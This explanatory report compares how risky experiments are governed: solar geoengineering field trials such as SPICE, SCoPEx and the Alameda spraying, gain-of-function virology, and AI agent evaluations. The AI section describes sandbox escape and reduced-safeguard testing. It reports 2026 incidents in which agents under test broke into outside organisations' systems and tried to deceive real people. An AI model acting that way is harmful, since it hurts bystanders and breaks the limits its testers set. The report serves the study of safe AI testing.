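# Governing experiments that are risky to run: solar geoengineering trials, gain-of-function research and AI agent tests

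## What makes an experiment dangerous to run?

Most experiments put at risk only the people who run them or volunteer to take part. Running a smaller number can also harm bystanders, meaning people or organisations that the experiment affects but that never agreed to take part. Three kinds, which come from different sciences and follow different rules, have caused particular dispute: outdoor trials of solar geoengineering, laboratory work that may make a pathogen more dangerous, and tests in which an AI agent can reach live computer systems or real people.

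### Solar geoengineering trials

Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification, means cooling the Earth by reflecting more sunlight back to space. Researchers have concentrated on two methods. Stratospheric aerosol injection would release fine particles, or a gas that turns into particles, about 20 km up. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put roughly 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius for a couple of years. Marine cloud brightening would spray sea-salt particles to make low clouds over the ocean more reflective, as ship exhaust sometimes does. Neither method removes greenhouse gases. The particles drop out of the air, so somebody would have to keep replacing them, possibly for decades or centuries, according to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation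 modification* (2025).

Proposed trials are far smaller than that, ranging from a balloon carrying a few hundred grams of mineral powder to an aircraft releasing some tonnes of sulphur dioxide, with instruments following the plume. The usual aim is to correct the climate models that supply nearly all the evidence on the subject. *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?* (O'Loughlin and Visioni, 2025) explains where the models fall short. A global model divides the atmosphere into large cells, but particles form, collide and clump together at scales far smaller than a cell, so modellers use simplified formulas for these processes. The formulas differ from model to model, and small differences in particle size grow into large differences in where the particles travel and how much light they reflect.

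Laboratories are of limited help because stratospheric conditions are hard to reproduce indoors. Volcanic eruptions are an imperfect substitute because they are vastly bigger than an aircraft plume and also release ash. In *Why field experiments will be necessary to understand stratospheric aerosol injection*, Reflective, a group that favours field experiments, divides the path from released gas to reflected sunlight into seven processes. It judges three of them poorly understood: how the gas mixes in the aircraft's wake, how the plume spreads, and how new particles form. These three come early, so a mistake about any of them carries through to the later steps. O'Loughlin and Visioni defend some small field experiments but accept that they cannot settle most large-scale questions, such as what would happen to the monsoons.

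### Gain-of-function research

In biology, a gain of function is any mutation that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and such mutations arise in nature all the time. People in policy debates use the term more narrowly, for work that may make a pathogen more dangerous. They began using it in 2011 in response to two studies of the H5N1 bird flu virus. In this work, researchers change a virus's genetic code and observe how this affects its ability to infect, spread or cause disease. An enhanced pathogen is one that laboratory work has made more transmissible, more virulent or harder to treat, whether or not the researchers intended it.

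The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) sets out the arguments for and against the research. H5N1 bird flu killed an estimated 60% of the people who caught it in the early 2000s, compared with about 1.1% for COVID-19 in one US estimate, but it does not spread easily between people. Supporters of the research want to know which mutations would make it spread easily, so that health agencies can watch for them and vaccine makers can prepare. Critics reply that the work has not led to medical countermeasures, and that computer modelling, universal vaccines or faster vaccine manufacturing could achieve as much with less danger.

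Virologists work in closed laboratories, unlike climate scientists, who go outdoors because a laboratory cannot reproduce the atmosphere. Virology laboratories operate at one of four biosafety levels, with increasingly strict equipment and procedures, and the public is safe as long as the virus does not escape.

### Tests of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. Developers and government institutes test agents to learn what they can do, including harmful tasks such as breaking into a company's network. The standard precaution is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent from affecting other systems. In a typical security test, the sandbox contains a simulated network with secret data hidden in it, and the agent has to find and extract the data.

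Sandbox results can overstate or understate what an agent can do, according to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026). Scores are too high because any task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough for developers to train on. They are too low when an agent that could do the task fails because of something incidental, such as a CAPTCHA. Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to add a few long, messy tasks, mostly in real settings, and to study closely what the agent did. Their first example was getting an app published in Apple's App Store.

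A test in which an agent can reach live systems or real people is an open-environment evaluation, whether the testers intended that access or left it open by mistake. To measure the most a model can do, many security tests also use reduced-safeguard testing, in which the testers switch off the filters that block misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, writes in its *Incident Report* (2026) that it gave agents the open internet because a capable human attacker would have it, and disabled the filters to expose the model's underlying ability. The developer Anthropic also tests its Claude models without the usual safeguards, and says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that this is safe only if the test is properly contained.

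### Four kinds of risk

The simplest danger is direct harm from the material released. For a small aerosol trial, this danger is tiny. Reflective estimates the cooling from 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide using a high published figure of 0.1°C per million tonnes, which gives one millionth of a degree. Allowing for local effects ten times larger gives a hundred-thousandth of a degree, while a weather station measures to within about 0.3°C. The same method puts the loss of polar ozone at 0.00002%, against ordinary daily swings of about 1%. This simple scaling is crude, and Reflective wants the experiments to happen, but the temperature estimate would have to be about 30,000 times too low before a thermometer could register the change. The serious physical hazard is to the crew, because pure sulphur dioxide is toxic to handle.

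Escape is a different kind of danger because the experimenters no longer control the dose. A virus multiplies, unlike a fixed quantity of released gas, so a single infected laboratory worker could in principle start a pandemic of a strain that evades existing immunity and treatments. This risk dominates the argument over gain-of-function research. Nobody has a reliable figure for how likely it is, and more careful calculations cannot settle the dispute with the data available. The Congressional Research Service found that no single repository collects reports of laboratory accidents, and that many reports never leave the institution where the accident happened. An AI agent can also escape from its sandbox. Even without multiplying, it can be dangerous because it keeps choosing actions once it is out, and its testers cannot list in advance everything it might try.

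Harm to bystanders overlaps with both of these but also raises the question of consent. A volunteer in a drug trial hears the risks and signs a form, but researchers working with a potential pandemic virus cannot ask everyone who could fall ill. In tests of AI agents, the bystanders are usually particular people and firms whom the testers could have identified, or at least kept out of the agents' reach. Harm to bystanders is the leading risk in AI testing, as in the 2026 incidents, when agents under test broke into the systems of outside organisations and tried to deceive real people. Agents can cause such harm without escaping, since AISI had deliberately allowed the internet access that its agents misused.

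The last risk is that an experiment works as planned and hurts nobody, but leaves behind knowledge or momentum that makes something worse possible. In pathogen research, a published result could guide someone who wants to build a weapon. AI testers face a milder version of this risk. Kapoor and colleagues gave Apple four weeks' notice before publishing their App Store result, because it implied that agents might soon flood app stores with spam.

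Most of the argument over solar geoengineering experiments is about this fourth risk. The planned Harvard balloon trial known as SCoPEx would have released a few kilograms of material, less than a typical plane flight, and the release itself was nobody's main objection. *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021), a report by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, states the concern that research could make solar geoengineering look like a legitimate answer to climate change, weaken efforts to cut emissions, and create a community with a stake in moving to full use. The climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann, whom O'Loughlin and Visioni quote, add that even small trials help develop a technology that someone else might deploy.

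Legal scholars have replied that opponents often assert a slide from research to deployment without explaining how it would happen. No one has proposed a plausible mechanism, according to Legal Planet's *The US National Academies on Solar Geoengineering Research and Governance* (2021). That is a fair challenge to the claim that trials lead inevitably to use, but a weaker one to the claim that early results change what funders and politicians will consider. The National Academies took that possibility seriously enough to recommend keeping the research budget small. Opponents are also right to look past the first small trial, because supporters plan to release more than a few tonnes. Reflective's research roadmap includes a release of about a tenth of the 300,000 tonnes that the Ruang volcano emitted in 2024. According to the group, that would still be too little to affect the climate, but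 satellites could follow it for months.

The National Academies found that the US statutes and liability rules that might apply to outdoor solar geoengineering trials deal with physical impacts, not wider social or ethical concerns. A trial can therefore meet every legal requirement even if nobody has considered those concerns, which are the main subject of dispute.

### The risk of not testing

Refusing to experiment has costs as well, and they differ between the three fields because different things happen if nobody runs the test.

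If nobody runs an aerosol trial, the climate will keep warming and a government may decide to inject particles anyway. The Royal Society warns that a careless deployment, for example in one hemisphere only, could greatly alter tropical rainfall. Learning from the deployment itself would be slow, because natural variation is so large that confidently detecting an effect on surface temperature might take decades. This is why Reflective calls avoiding field experiments the "reckless" position. The argument is good for questions that small trials can answer, but O'Loughlin and Visioni's caution about monsoons suggests that monsoon effects are not among them. Blocking open research may also drive it out of public view. Talati (2025), a member of two committees set up to oversee such research, expects in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* that work which cannot succeed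 in public will move to private companies or militaries.

Not running the experiment is a more attractive option with pathogens, because an enhanced virus will not exist unless someone makes it or it arises naturally. The case for making it depends on the virus being likely to arise naturally, and on vaccine makers learning something from the experiment that they could not learn more safely. Some ethicists would allow the work only where no safer method offers the same public health benefit.

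An untested AI model may well be released anyway, and its users, some of them criminals, would then be the first to discover what it can do. Weak tests carry a similar danger. AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget evaluations can understate a model's ability to mount cyberattacks, as MLex reported in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Regulators also face what experts call an "evidence dilemma", according to UNRIC's *AI explained*, a United Nations guide. They want reliable data before writing rules, but the technology may have changed by the time the data exist.

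Testers have strong reasons to make tests realistic, but a fully realistic test without precautions could cause the harm it was meant to warn of. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes this point in a footnote, and adds that testers could make current tests much more realistic with little added danger by setting harmless goals and keeping the agent contained. The danger of an AI test therefore often depends on how well the test is built. A virologist studying the dangerous property itself has less room to reduce the danger through experimental design.

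### The instruments of control

Governments, funders and institutions have a fairly short list of tools for deciding whether a risky experiment goes ahead.

- Review threshold: a stated level of size, hazard or capability above which the rules require more review or forbid the experiment. The National Academies proposed one for outdoor trials, limiting the material released to much less than accepted sources such as fireworks or aircraft emit. Redmond Roche, Hernandez-Galindo and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiating Solar Radiation Modification Field Experiments*, object to a simple line between small and large, because many plausible trials fall in between.
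- Advisory board: a review body that can only recommend. The researchers or their institution may overrule it.
- Binding board: a review body whose refusal stops the experiment.
- Stage gate: a checkpoint where a project must meet listed conditions before it may continue.
- Permit: legal permission from a public authority for a particular activity, often at a particular place. The authority can normally consider only what the relevant law covers.
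- Funding condition: a rule that researchers accept in return for money. It does not bind those who pay their own way, and a 2023 estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service put a quarter of US research on human pathogens in the private sector.
- Consultation: asking people outside the project for their views or their agreement. Talati separates helping to design the research, having a say in where it happens, and giving or withholding consent. It can also concern a whole field: in UKRI's *Public dialogue explores solar radiation modification research*, from Britain's public research funder, participants welcomed computer modelling, but many urged caution about going outdoors.
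- Pause: a stop to particular work for a time.
- Moratorium: the suspension of a whole class of work until some condition is met, such as the adoption of a new policy.
- Ban: a prohibition with no built-in end. Lifting it takes a fresh decision, whereas a moratorium names in advance what would end it.

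## Why were reviewed solar geoengineering trials cancelled?

Between 2012 and 2024, three well-known outdoor trials of solar geoengineering ended early. Independent panels had reviewed SPICE, a British test of a balloon and hose, and SCoPEx, the Harvard balloon experiment. The third, in Alameda, California, had no such panel, and its organisers did not tell the public about it until it had begun. Nobody showed that any of the releases would do physical harm, so the trials were stopped for other reasons.

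### SPICE

In 2010, after the Royal Society had called for research into geoengineering, Britain's public research councils held a workshop to generate project ideas. They funded two, including Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE). Most of SPICE's work took place indoors and involved choosing candidate particles, designing ways to lift them, and modelling their effects on the climate. The outdoor part, which the team called the testbed, was a one-twentieth scale model of a delivery system. A balloon would hold up a 1 km hose, and the team would pump 150 litres of water, about two bathfuls, through it and spray the water over an empty field. The engineers wanted to know how a balloon and its tether move in the wind.

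University ethics committees approved the testbed provided that it was safe and legal, according to Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo (2013) in *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research*. The research councils also required it to pass a stage gate. They would release the money only after hearing from an independent panel, as Jinnah and Dove (2025) explain in *Solar radiation management*. The panel could only advise the councils, which could stop the test by withholding the money.

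The panel consisted of an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, a member of a civil society group and two social scientists. Its chair, the social scientist Phil Macnaghten, lists the five criteria in *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body* (2023). The team had to show that the test was safe and complied with regulations. It also had to explain the project clearly to outsiders, describe the technology's possible later uses and their effects, and have a way to find out what the public and interested groups thought of those uses.

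In June 2011 the panel passed the testbed on safety and regulation and marked everything else "passed pending". According to the University of Durham's *Governing science and technology responsibly*, it wanted a communications plan, a review of the risks and uncertainties of solar geoengineering, and wider engagement with interested groups. In September the team nevertheless announced in a press release that the test would go ahead within a few months. Fifty non-governmental organisations (NGOs) signed a letter demanding that the project's main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), and the energy secretary cancel it. After consulting Macnaghten, EPSRC postponed the test so that the team could do the work the panel had asked for.

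Macnaghten and his colleague Richard Owen wrote in *Nature* that November that the team should not have announced a date for the trial before meeting the criteria, and that the governance framework should have existed before the project did. Matt Watson, the volcanologist who led SPICE, quoted them in *Good governance for geoengineering* (2011), a post on his blog The Reluctant Geoengineer, and mostly agreed. But he said the team had announced the date in order to be open, and had needed clearer signals that the funders were likely to enforce the gate.

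During the delay, researchers working with SPICE interviewed 12 people from NGOs, 11 scientists and 6 others, and held a workshop for 15. They had sought critics willing to be constructive, so the sample does not represent the public. Even so, Stilgoe and colleagues were surprised by how much the participants agreed. Most thought the test posed no direct environmental risk, and most still thought it was contentious. One said, "The purpose was the problem," an objection that more safety work could not have answered.

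Then it emerged that Peter Davidson, a consultant who took part in the 2010 workshop, had applied for a patent on the delivery apparatus before SPICE was proposed. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* names two Cambridge engineers, Hugh Hunt and Chris Burgoyne, as his co-applicants, though Stilgoe and colleagues describe the SPICE researchers as listed inventors who held no rights in it. All the project's members had agreed not to profit from its results, but most learned the details of the application only a year into the project. Watson reported the application to the research councils, which began an external investigation, according to his statement in a discussion thread started by Carana (2012), *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row*. Nobody accused the engineers of wrongdoing, but opponents saw the patent as linking a trial that would have pumped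 water through a hose to the future commercial use of geoengineering.

In May 2012 the team cancelled the testbed. Watson gave three reasons in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon*. First, no international agreement governed such work, and a demonstration felt premature to him, though not to many of his colleagues. The second reason was the patent. Third, discussing these issues properly would take time, and the test was useful only if its results came early enough to inform the rest of the project, so postponing it again amounted to cancelling it. The indoor research continued.

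Others involved emphasised different reasons. Hunt pointed to the funder, which had not given permission, and said that the team had "had enough of waiting". The University of Durham, where Macnaghten worked, credits the review framework with bringing about the withdrawal, but it was writing for a national assessment of research impact and so had a reason to claim credit. *A charter for geoengineering*, an article in *Nature*, reported at the time that Watson called the conflict of interest over the patent a decisive factor.

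### SCoPEx

The Harvard team planned to release between 100 g and 2 kg of particles of calcium carbonate, the mineral in limestone, from a balloon about 20 km up. Propellers would mix the particles into a body of air roughly 1 km long and 100 m across, then drive the balloon slowly back through it so its instruments could measure how the particles interacted, scattered light and changed the surrounding chemistry. The Keutsch Group, the laboratory behind the experiment, hoped to follow the plume for more than 24 hours. It chose calcium carbonate because the mineral should heat the stratosphere less than sulphates do and might destroy less ozone. Nobody knew how calcium carbonate would react in the stratosphere, since it does not occur there naturally. The group might have released sulphates later.

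Researchers first proposed SCoPEx in 2014, and Harvard set up an independent advisory committee for it in 2019. The committee was to advise the university on whether the experiment should go ahead and on what conditions, according to the *Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) Advisory Committee Final Report*. Its advice was nearly binding in practice, because the researchers promised not to fly without its recommendation.

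No one had written rules for such an experiment, so the committee wrote them as it went along. Its framework covered engineering safety, scientific merit, finances, legal compliance and engagement with society. The financial review examined donors, conflicts of interest and patents. Engagement took up much of the committee's time, according to Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*. The committee settled on four principles for engagement: starting as early as possible, including social scientists on the research team, not presuming to know what a community will worry about, and planning how to respond to what the community says.

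The committee had not finished this work when the researchers asked to make a June 2021 flight from the Esrange space centre near Kiruna, in northern Sweden, to test the balloon's steering, power and communications. The balloon would carry no particles or equipment for releasing them. In its notice of the flight, which Robock (2020) forwarded in *Fwd: SCoPEx Proposed Platform Launch Announcement*, the committee promised financial, legal and technical reviews by 15 February and a decision after that, but did not mention consulting anyone in Sweden.

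Kiruna lies in Sápmi, the homeland of the Saami people. On 21 February the president of the Saami Council, which represents them, sent the committee an open letter co-signed by the heads of three Swedish environmental groups. The *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* demanded that the flight be cancelled and complained that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society at large. According to Swedes in the States, it also pointed out that the committee deciding on a flight in Sweden had no Swedish member.

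David Keith, one of the project's leaders, replied that the team had spoken to Swedish researchers and to the government, and had offered the Saami Council a meeting after hearing its concerns. The council refused. In *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun* (Kahn and Levien, 2021), the council's vice president, Åsa Larsson-Blind, said that the equipment test carried limited risks, but she objected to solar geoengineering experiments anywhere. She feared that others would treat a meeting as a negotiation in which changes to the plan could win the council's agreement.

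Sweden had not been the first choice. The Keutsch Group says it went there because the pandemic and scheduling problems had left no American balloon operator able to launch in early summer. The Saami Council's *Petition to shut down the SCoPEx project* says instead that Indigenous peoples in the United States had already stopped the flight there. At least one of these accounts is incomplete. The move mattered because Harvard had designed the committee for a domestic experiment, as Talati (2024) points out in *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance*.

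On 31 March 2021 the committee recommended suspending equipment flights in Sweden until it had listened to Swedish and Indigenous views and could make a final recommendation. The same day, the Swedish Space Corporation (SSC), the state-owned company that runs Esrange, announced that it would not fly the balloon. It gave scientists' divisions over geoengineering as its reason, as The Jakarta Post's *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) reported. Earlier that month, in its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021), SSC had called the committee's approval a prerequisite but kept the final decision for itself, and had said that the flight had to be ethically appropriate as well as legal.

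The planned engagement in Sweden never took place. The researchers considered flying in the United States instead but did not, and in August 2023 they told the committee they had suspended the project. On 18 March 2024 the principal investigator, Frank Keutsch, ended it permanently, as Shaw and Stock announced for Harvard in *An Update on SCoPEx*. Keutsch said he wanted to move on to other research. Jinnah and Dove also mention problems with public engagement and several technical problems.

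The committee published its final report the same day. It had never finished its deliberations, so the report describes a method for reviewing experiments but makes no recommendation on this one. In its closing statement, forwarded by Lockley (2024) in *Fwd: Final Report from the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, the committee asked Harvard to set clear criteria and decision points for any future launch, to engage the people living near the launch site first, and to restore some form of oversight if it returned to such research. Sikina Jinnah, who co-chaired the committee for nearly two years, told UC Santa Cruz that she and some other members would have needed to see more work on engagement before recommending that the experiment go ahead.

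### Alameda

The Alameda organisers took the opposite approach. In April 2024 researchers from the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from the deck of the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier moored in San Francisco Bay. As a step towards marine cloud brightening, they were studying the size and spread of the particles and how well their sprayers worked. They planned to spray less than 100 tons a year, according to Talati. That limit is far above the amount of material in either balloon project, though they were spraying only salt.

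The organisers had permission from city staff and had made sure the work was legal, but they did not create a review body and deliberately kept the test quiet. A *New York Times* article published after the spraying began, and quoted by Jinnah and Dove, reported that the organisers had kept the details "tightly held" for fear that critics would try to stop them. The day after the article appeared, SilverLining, a non-profit that helped fund the work, announced that the ship would also serve as a place for public engagement.

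Local officials and residents now learned the full scope of the project, which was already running. The city council paused the spraying and later voted unanimously to reject the project. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) reports that residents had raised concerns about possible health risks and the lack of openness. One person at the meeting accused the organisers of going to "great lengths to avoid any public scrutiny". Independent studies found no harm to public health or the environment, Talati writes, but by then the argument was largely about whether the city could trust people who had kept the project secret.

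### Did review cause the cancellations?

Review caused a cancellation only if the trial would have gone ahead without it, and SPICE comes closest to meeting that condition. The ethics committees had approved the testbed, the panel was satisfied that it was safe, and the team had announced that it was going ahead. Without the stage gate, the team would probably have pumped water up the hose in the autumn of 2011. The gate only delayed the test, but the delay led to its cancellation because the project had a fixed term and the patent dispute broke out in the meantime. The order of events suggests that outside pressure also contributed, since the panel asked for more work in June but EPSRC postponed the test only after the press release and the NGOs' letter.

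The case that review led to cancellation is weaker for SCoPEx. The Swedish Space Corporation refused the flight for its own reason, and could have done so without a committee. The objections also came from outside the committee, although it gave objectors somewhere to send their letter and, in December 2020, gave six months' notice of when and where the balloon would fly. After 2021 nobody turned down a particle release, because the project never got far enough for the committee to rule on one. Waiting for a committee that was still developing its procedures probably weakened the project, but so did the search for a balloon operator and the technical difficulties. The published accounts do not show which mattered most.

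Alameda is a useful comparison because the organisers skipped independent review and still had their experiment stopped. They started spraying, which neither balloon team did. But once people found out, they resented the secrecy as well as having any doubts about geoengineering, and a council with power over the site could act on both.

A better explanation for all three cancellations is that people objected to the trials' purpose, and that whoever controlled the money or the site shared the objection or did not want to be caught up in it. Stilgoe and colleagues offer some support for this with the example of E-PEACE, which ran an outdoor experiment on cloud formation at about the same time as SPICE. The experiment was plainly relevant to geoengineering, but its researchers did not call it that, and it avoided some of the attention that SPICE attracted. This is only one comparison, and the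 two experiments differed in other ways, but it fits the interviews, in which people worried about the purpose of SPICE and hardly at all about the water.

Some researchers have concluded that they should be less open. One of SCoPEx's lead investigators said after the Swedish flight was cancelled that if the team tried again, "we won't be open in the same way". Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the advisory committee for part of its life, quotes the remark with alarm in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*. Judging by Alameda, being less open seems a poor strategy even for the researchers themselves, at least when the experiment is visible and in the middle of a city. A small release from a remote site might well go unnoticed.

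Bedsworth thinks the real fault was that the SCoPEx committee arrived too late to influence the researchers' early choices. Outsiders saw it as an afterthought or, worse, as a way to justify the project. Nobody had settled whether the committee or the researchers should lead the engagement. In *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*, published in *Science* in August 2024, ten committee members (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024) argue that rules set in advance, and either standardised or centrally run, would ease such tensions. According to Jinnah and Dove, the committee regarded oversight built for a single experiment as a last resort and wanted governance in place long before researchers finalise their plans.

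Earlier rules would have spared both balloon teams some trouble. SPICE would have known what its stage-gate review required before announcing a date, and the Harvard team might have talked to the Saami Council before signing up with a Swedish launch company. But earlier rules would not have satisfied people who opposed the purpose of the research, however well its organisers behaved. The SPICE panel met such objections even though it already worked for national funders and applied written criteria, which is part of what the committee members recommend.

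### What opponents won, and who had no say

Opponents regard the cancellations as victories won by their own campaigns. The Saami Council lists stopping SCoPEx among its results for the year in its *Annual Report 2021*. When Harvard ended the project, the Hands Off Mother Earth (HOME) Alliance, a coalition of groups opposed to geoengineering, responded with *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar geoengineering experiment* (Geoengineering Monitor, 2024). In it, Silvia Ribeiro of the ETC Group says the ultimate goal of such experiments is to legitimise large-scale use. By that reasoning, even a harmless balloon flight is worth stopping because it would help to do that.

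Opposition stopped the flights, but other work on solar geoengineering continued. SPICE carried on indoors, Harvard kept its research programme, and other groups have since released material outdoors. The opponents have said openly that better procedure would not satisfy them. In 2021 they said that community consultation "cannot resolve" the fundamental risks, according to Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight*. The same article accuses SCoPEx of violating the Saami right to free, prior and informed consent under the United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights. Opponents can consistently want a right to refuse and intend to use it, but this means the SCoPEx committee could have carried out its engagement perfectly and still been refused.

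Legal Planet's *Solar Geoengineering and Public Engagement Trolling* makes the sharpest criticism of this strategy. According to the article, campaigners who could not win an argument against all research succeed instead by demanding procedures that are hard to oppose and never quite finished, and the resulting delay harms people elsewhere. If solar geoengineering could reduce the damage from warming, the people with most at stake live in sub-Saharan Africa and south Asia, and nobody consulted them before the SPICE cancellation or the SCoPEx delay. Sweden, by contrast, is the fifth-least climate-vulnerable country on the index that the article uses. On this view, there is no strong reason to give local people a special say if the risks of a test are global and distant.

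The article is right about who was missing. The Saami Council and the Alameda council could speak for their own people but not for farmers in the Sahel. The researchers could not speak for those farmers either, and people in hot, poor countries may not want the experiments. In August 2023, African environment ministers called for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2024, the African Group of countries said solar geoengineering might pose existential risks to Africa, though it also proposed a scientific body on the subject with balanced regional membership. Mexico condemned experiments carried out without the consent of states, Indigenous peoples or local communities, and Jinnah and Dove interpret this as opposition that might end if consent were obtained. The SCoPEx committee's final report recommends both global and local dialogue,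 but the experiment ended before anyone had tried it.

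## Which solar geoengineering releases went ahead, and who allowed them?

Other outdoor work continued while SPICE, SCoPEx and the Alameda test were ending early. SRM360's *Outdoor SRM Experiments*, an overview from a website that follows the field, lists nine outdoor activities up to 2025 and counts only those three as cancelled. Permission for the others varied widely. An Australian regulator issued a permit for spraying sea salt over the Great Barrier Reef, whereas the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to write to a start-up to find out where it was launching balloons containing sulphur dioxide. Two newer efforts, a British public programme and a private company, are well funded but have so far released little or nothing into the air.

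### The Great Barrier Reef

Coral bleaches when warm water and strong light make it expel the algae that feed it. A team led by Southern Cross University hopes to prevent some bleaching by spraying seawater from a vessel during heatwaves, a technique called marine cloud brightening. The work belongs to the Reef Restoration and Adaptation Program, which the Australian and Queensland governments support.

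The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority, which regulates the park, granted a permit for the marine cloud brightening project on 11 December 2019. Government papers on the freedom-of-information site Right to Know (2021) describe the project as small and low-risk if the team took certain precautions. The team also needed approval for its sampling and analysis plan before starting. It ran the first trial in late March 2020 with 100 high-pressure nozzles, according to C2G's *Putting the Great Barrier Reef marine cloud brightening experiment into context* (2020), and a second in March 2021. Both took place off Townsville. The team sprayed for several hours and followed the plume with instruments, mainly to test the equipment and see how the salt behaved near the sea surface.

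In a 2025 paper listed by SRM360, the researchers reported that their first-generation sprayer had raised the concentration of particles at the height of the cloud base. This does not show that the clouds became brighter. David Mead of the Australian Institute of Marine Science told officials in 2022 that, at full scale, the method would probably have to cover at least a third of the Reef, because the water needs several weeks of slight shade and moves a long way in that time. He did not expect a proposal worth investing in for five to ten years.

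The permit covered the trial and its effects on the park. The park authority, GBRMPA, set out its general approach after the first trial, in its *Policy on Great Barrier Reef Interventions* (December 2020). SRM360 writes that the programme has worked closely since it began with the Traditional Owners, the Indigenous Australians with customary ties to the Reef. The Reef Restoration and Adaptation Program's *Cooling and Shading* calls engagement with them and with the public as critical to success as the engineering. However, working closely with the Traditional Owners does not in itself give them a right to refuse, and the formal permission came from the park authority.

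Australia was slower to tell other governments. A United Nations expert group had advised the members of the London Convention and Protocol, the treaties on dumping at sea, that nobody was actively developing a cloud-brightening trial. Australia corrected this in April 2021, after both trials had taken place, and offered more information on request. Greenpeace raised the subject that October. Australian officials noted that they were waiting for peer review before circulating anything, and wrote in their briefing for a meeting the following March that no quantitative data were available yet. A treaty amendment on marine geoengineering had not come into force, so other countries had few ways to press for more information.

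According to Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, the project was still running in late 2025. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) now funds the project's next stage, but by September 2026 the team had not carried out an outdoor test with ARIA's money.

### Make Sunsets

Make Sunsets, a two-person American company, has launched weather balloons containing small amounts of sulphur dioxide since 2023 and sold customers "cooling credits" for the launches. SRM360 calls the credits unverified and classes the launches as non-scientific, so the usual argument for small releases, that they will improve climate models, does not apply.

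Mexico acted before the United States did. By April 2025 the company was "already banned in Mexico", according to the EPA. The EPA had known of the launches since 2023 but had not looked into them. By April 2025 the company had reported more than 124 launches on its website, and the agency did not know where they took place, where the sulphur dioxide came from, or whether the company had contacted any state, local or federal air regulator.

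On 14 April 2025 the EPA demanded that Make Sunsets answer its questions within 30 days. The letter, by Tardif (2025), a senior official in the EPA's air office, relied on section 114 of the Clean Air Act, which lets the agency require information from anyone who runs a source of emissions or may know something relevant. If the company failed to reply, the EPA could order it to do so and fine it, and a false answer could be a crime. But the EPA did not use the letter to order the company to stop. Although it has regulated sulphur dioxide since 1971, it was still evaluating whether the Act applied to Make Sunsets. Its public notice of the case, dated the day after the letter, gives no outcome, so it is unclear what the demand achieved.

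The EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, objected to the sale of cooling credits as well as to the gas. He said the sales showed "how climate extremism has overtaken common sense", in a statement quoted by Inside Climate News' *As EPA Rolls Back Regulations for Large Industrial Polluters*. The agency was relaxing the rules for much larger polluters at the time. As with SPICE and SCoPEx, the purpose of the release bothered people more than the quantity. The European Commission, meanwhile, received recommendations to block the sale of cooling credits.

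These launches show how little a permit system may catch. A single authority decides who may work in a marine park, and a researcher on a grant answers to a funder. But Make Sunsets could buy a balloon and some gas with its own money, and the regulator had to find out afterwards what it had done.

### ARIA's programme

ARIA, a public agency launched in 2023, funds ambitious research. In May 2025 it announced £45 million for 21 projects on cooling the climate. According to SRM360, this made Britain the world's largest funder of such research. The programme now has 22 projects and a budget of £56.8 million. Most of the work is modelling, laboratory studies, monitoring of natural processes, or governance research, but five projects include outdoor experiments.

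Two of the five would spray seawater to brighten clouds, one in Britain and the other over the Great Barrier Reef. A third would give fog droplets an electric charge to see whether they reflect more light. In the fourth, a glider would carry milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere inside a container, and scientists would examine the dust after it came back. The fifth is an attempt to thicken Arctic sea ice by pumping seawater onto it in winter, so that less melts in summer.

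ARIA funds experiments on conditions set out in its *Programme oversight + governance*. The effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible, and researchers may not release toxic material. Researchers must also consult people near the site and involve them in designing the experiment. ARIA puts an experiment on hold if local support is insufficient. Independent assessors examine the environmental and legal consequences, and ARIA publishes their findings before the work starts. The teams have also signed a pledge to publish all their data and license any patents free of charge for research, a sensible precaution after the patent dispute that helped to end SPICE.

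The technical limits make approval easier but restrict what researchers can learn. They would almost certainly rule out the sulphur dioxide plumes that Reflective wants to track through the stratosphere. ARIA's only stratospheric experiment releases nothing, so researchers can use it to study how minerals age there but not how a plume mixes and spreads.

#### Who can stop an ARIA experiment?

An oversight committee reviews each experiment's scientific value, risks, local engagement and wider consequences for society. The committee is otherwise advisory, but the governance document attached to ARIA's *Environmental Information Regulations 2004 (“EIR”) Request* (2026) allows it to refuse funding the first time a team applies. The team must then address the committee's concerns and apply again. If the committee is still dissatisfied, it can only recommend refusal, and ARIA's chief executive,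 who answers to Parliament, decides.

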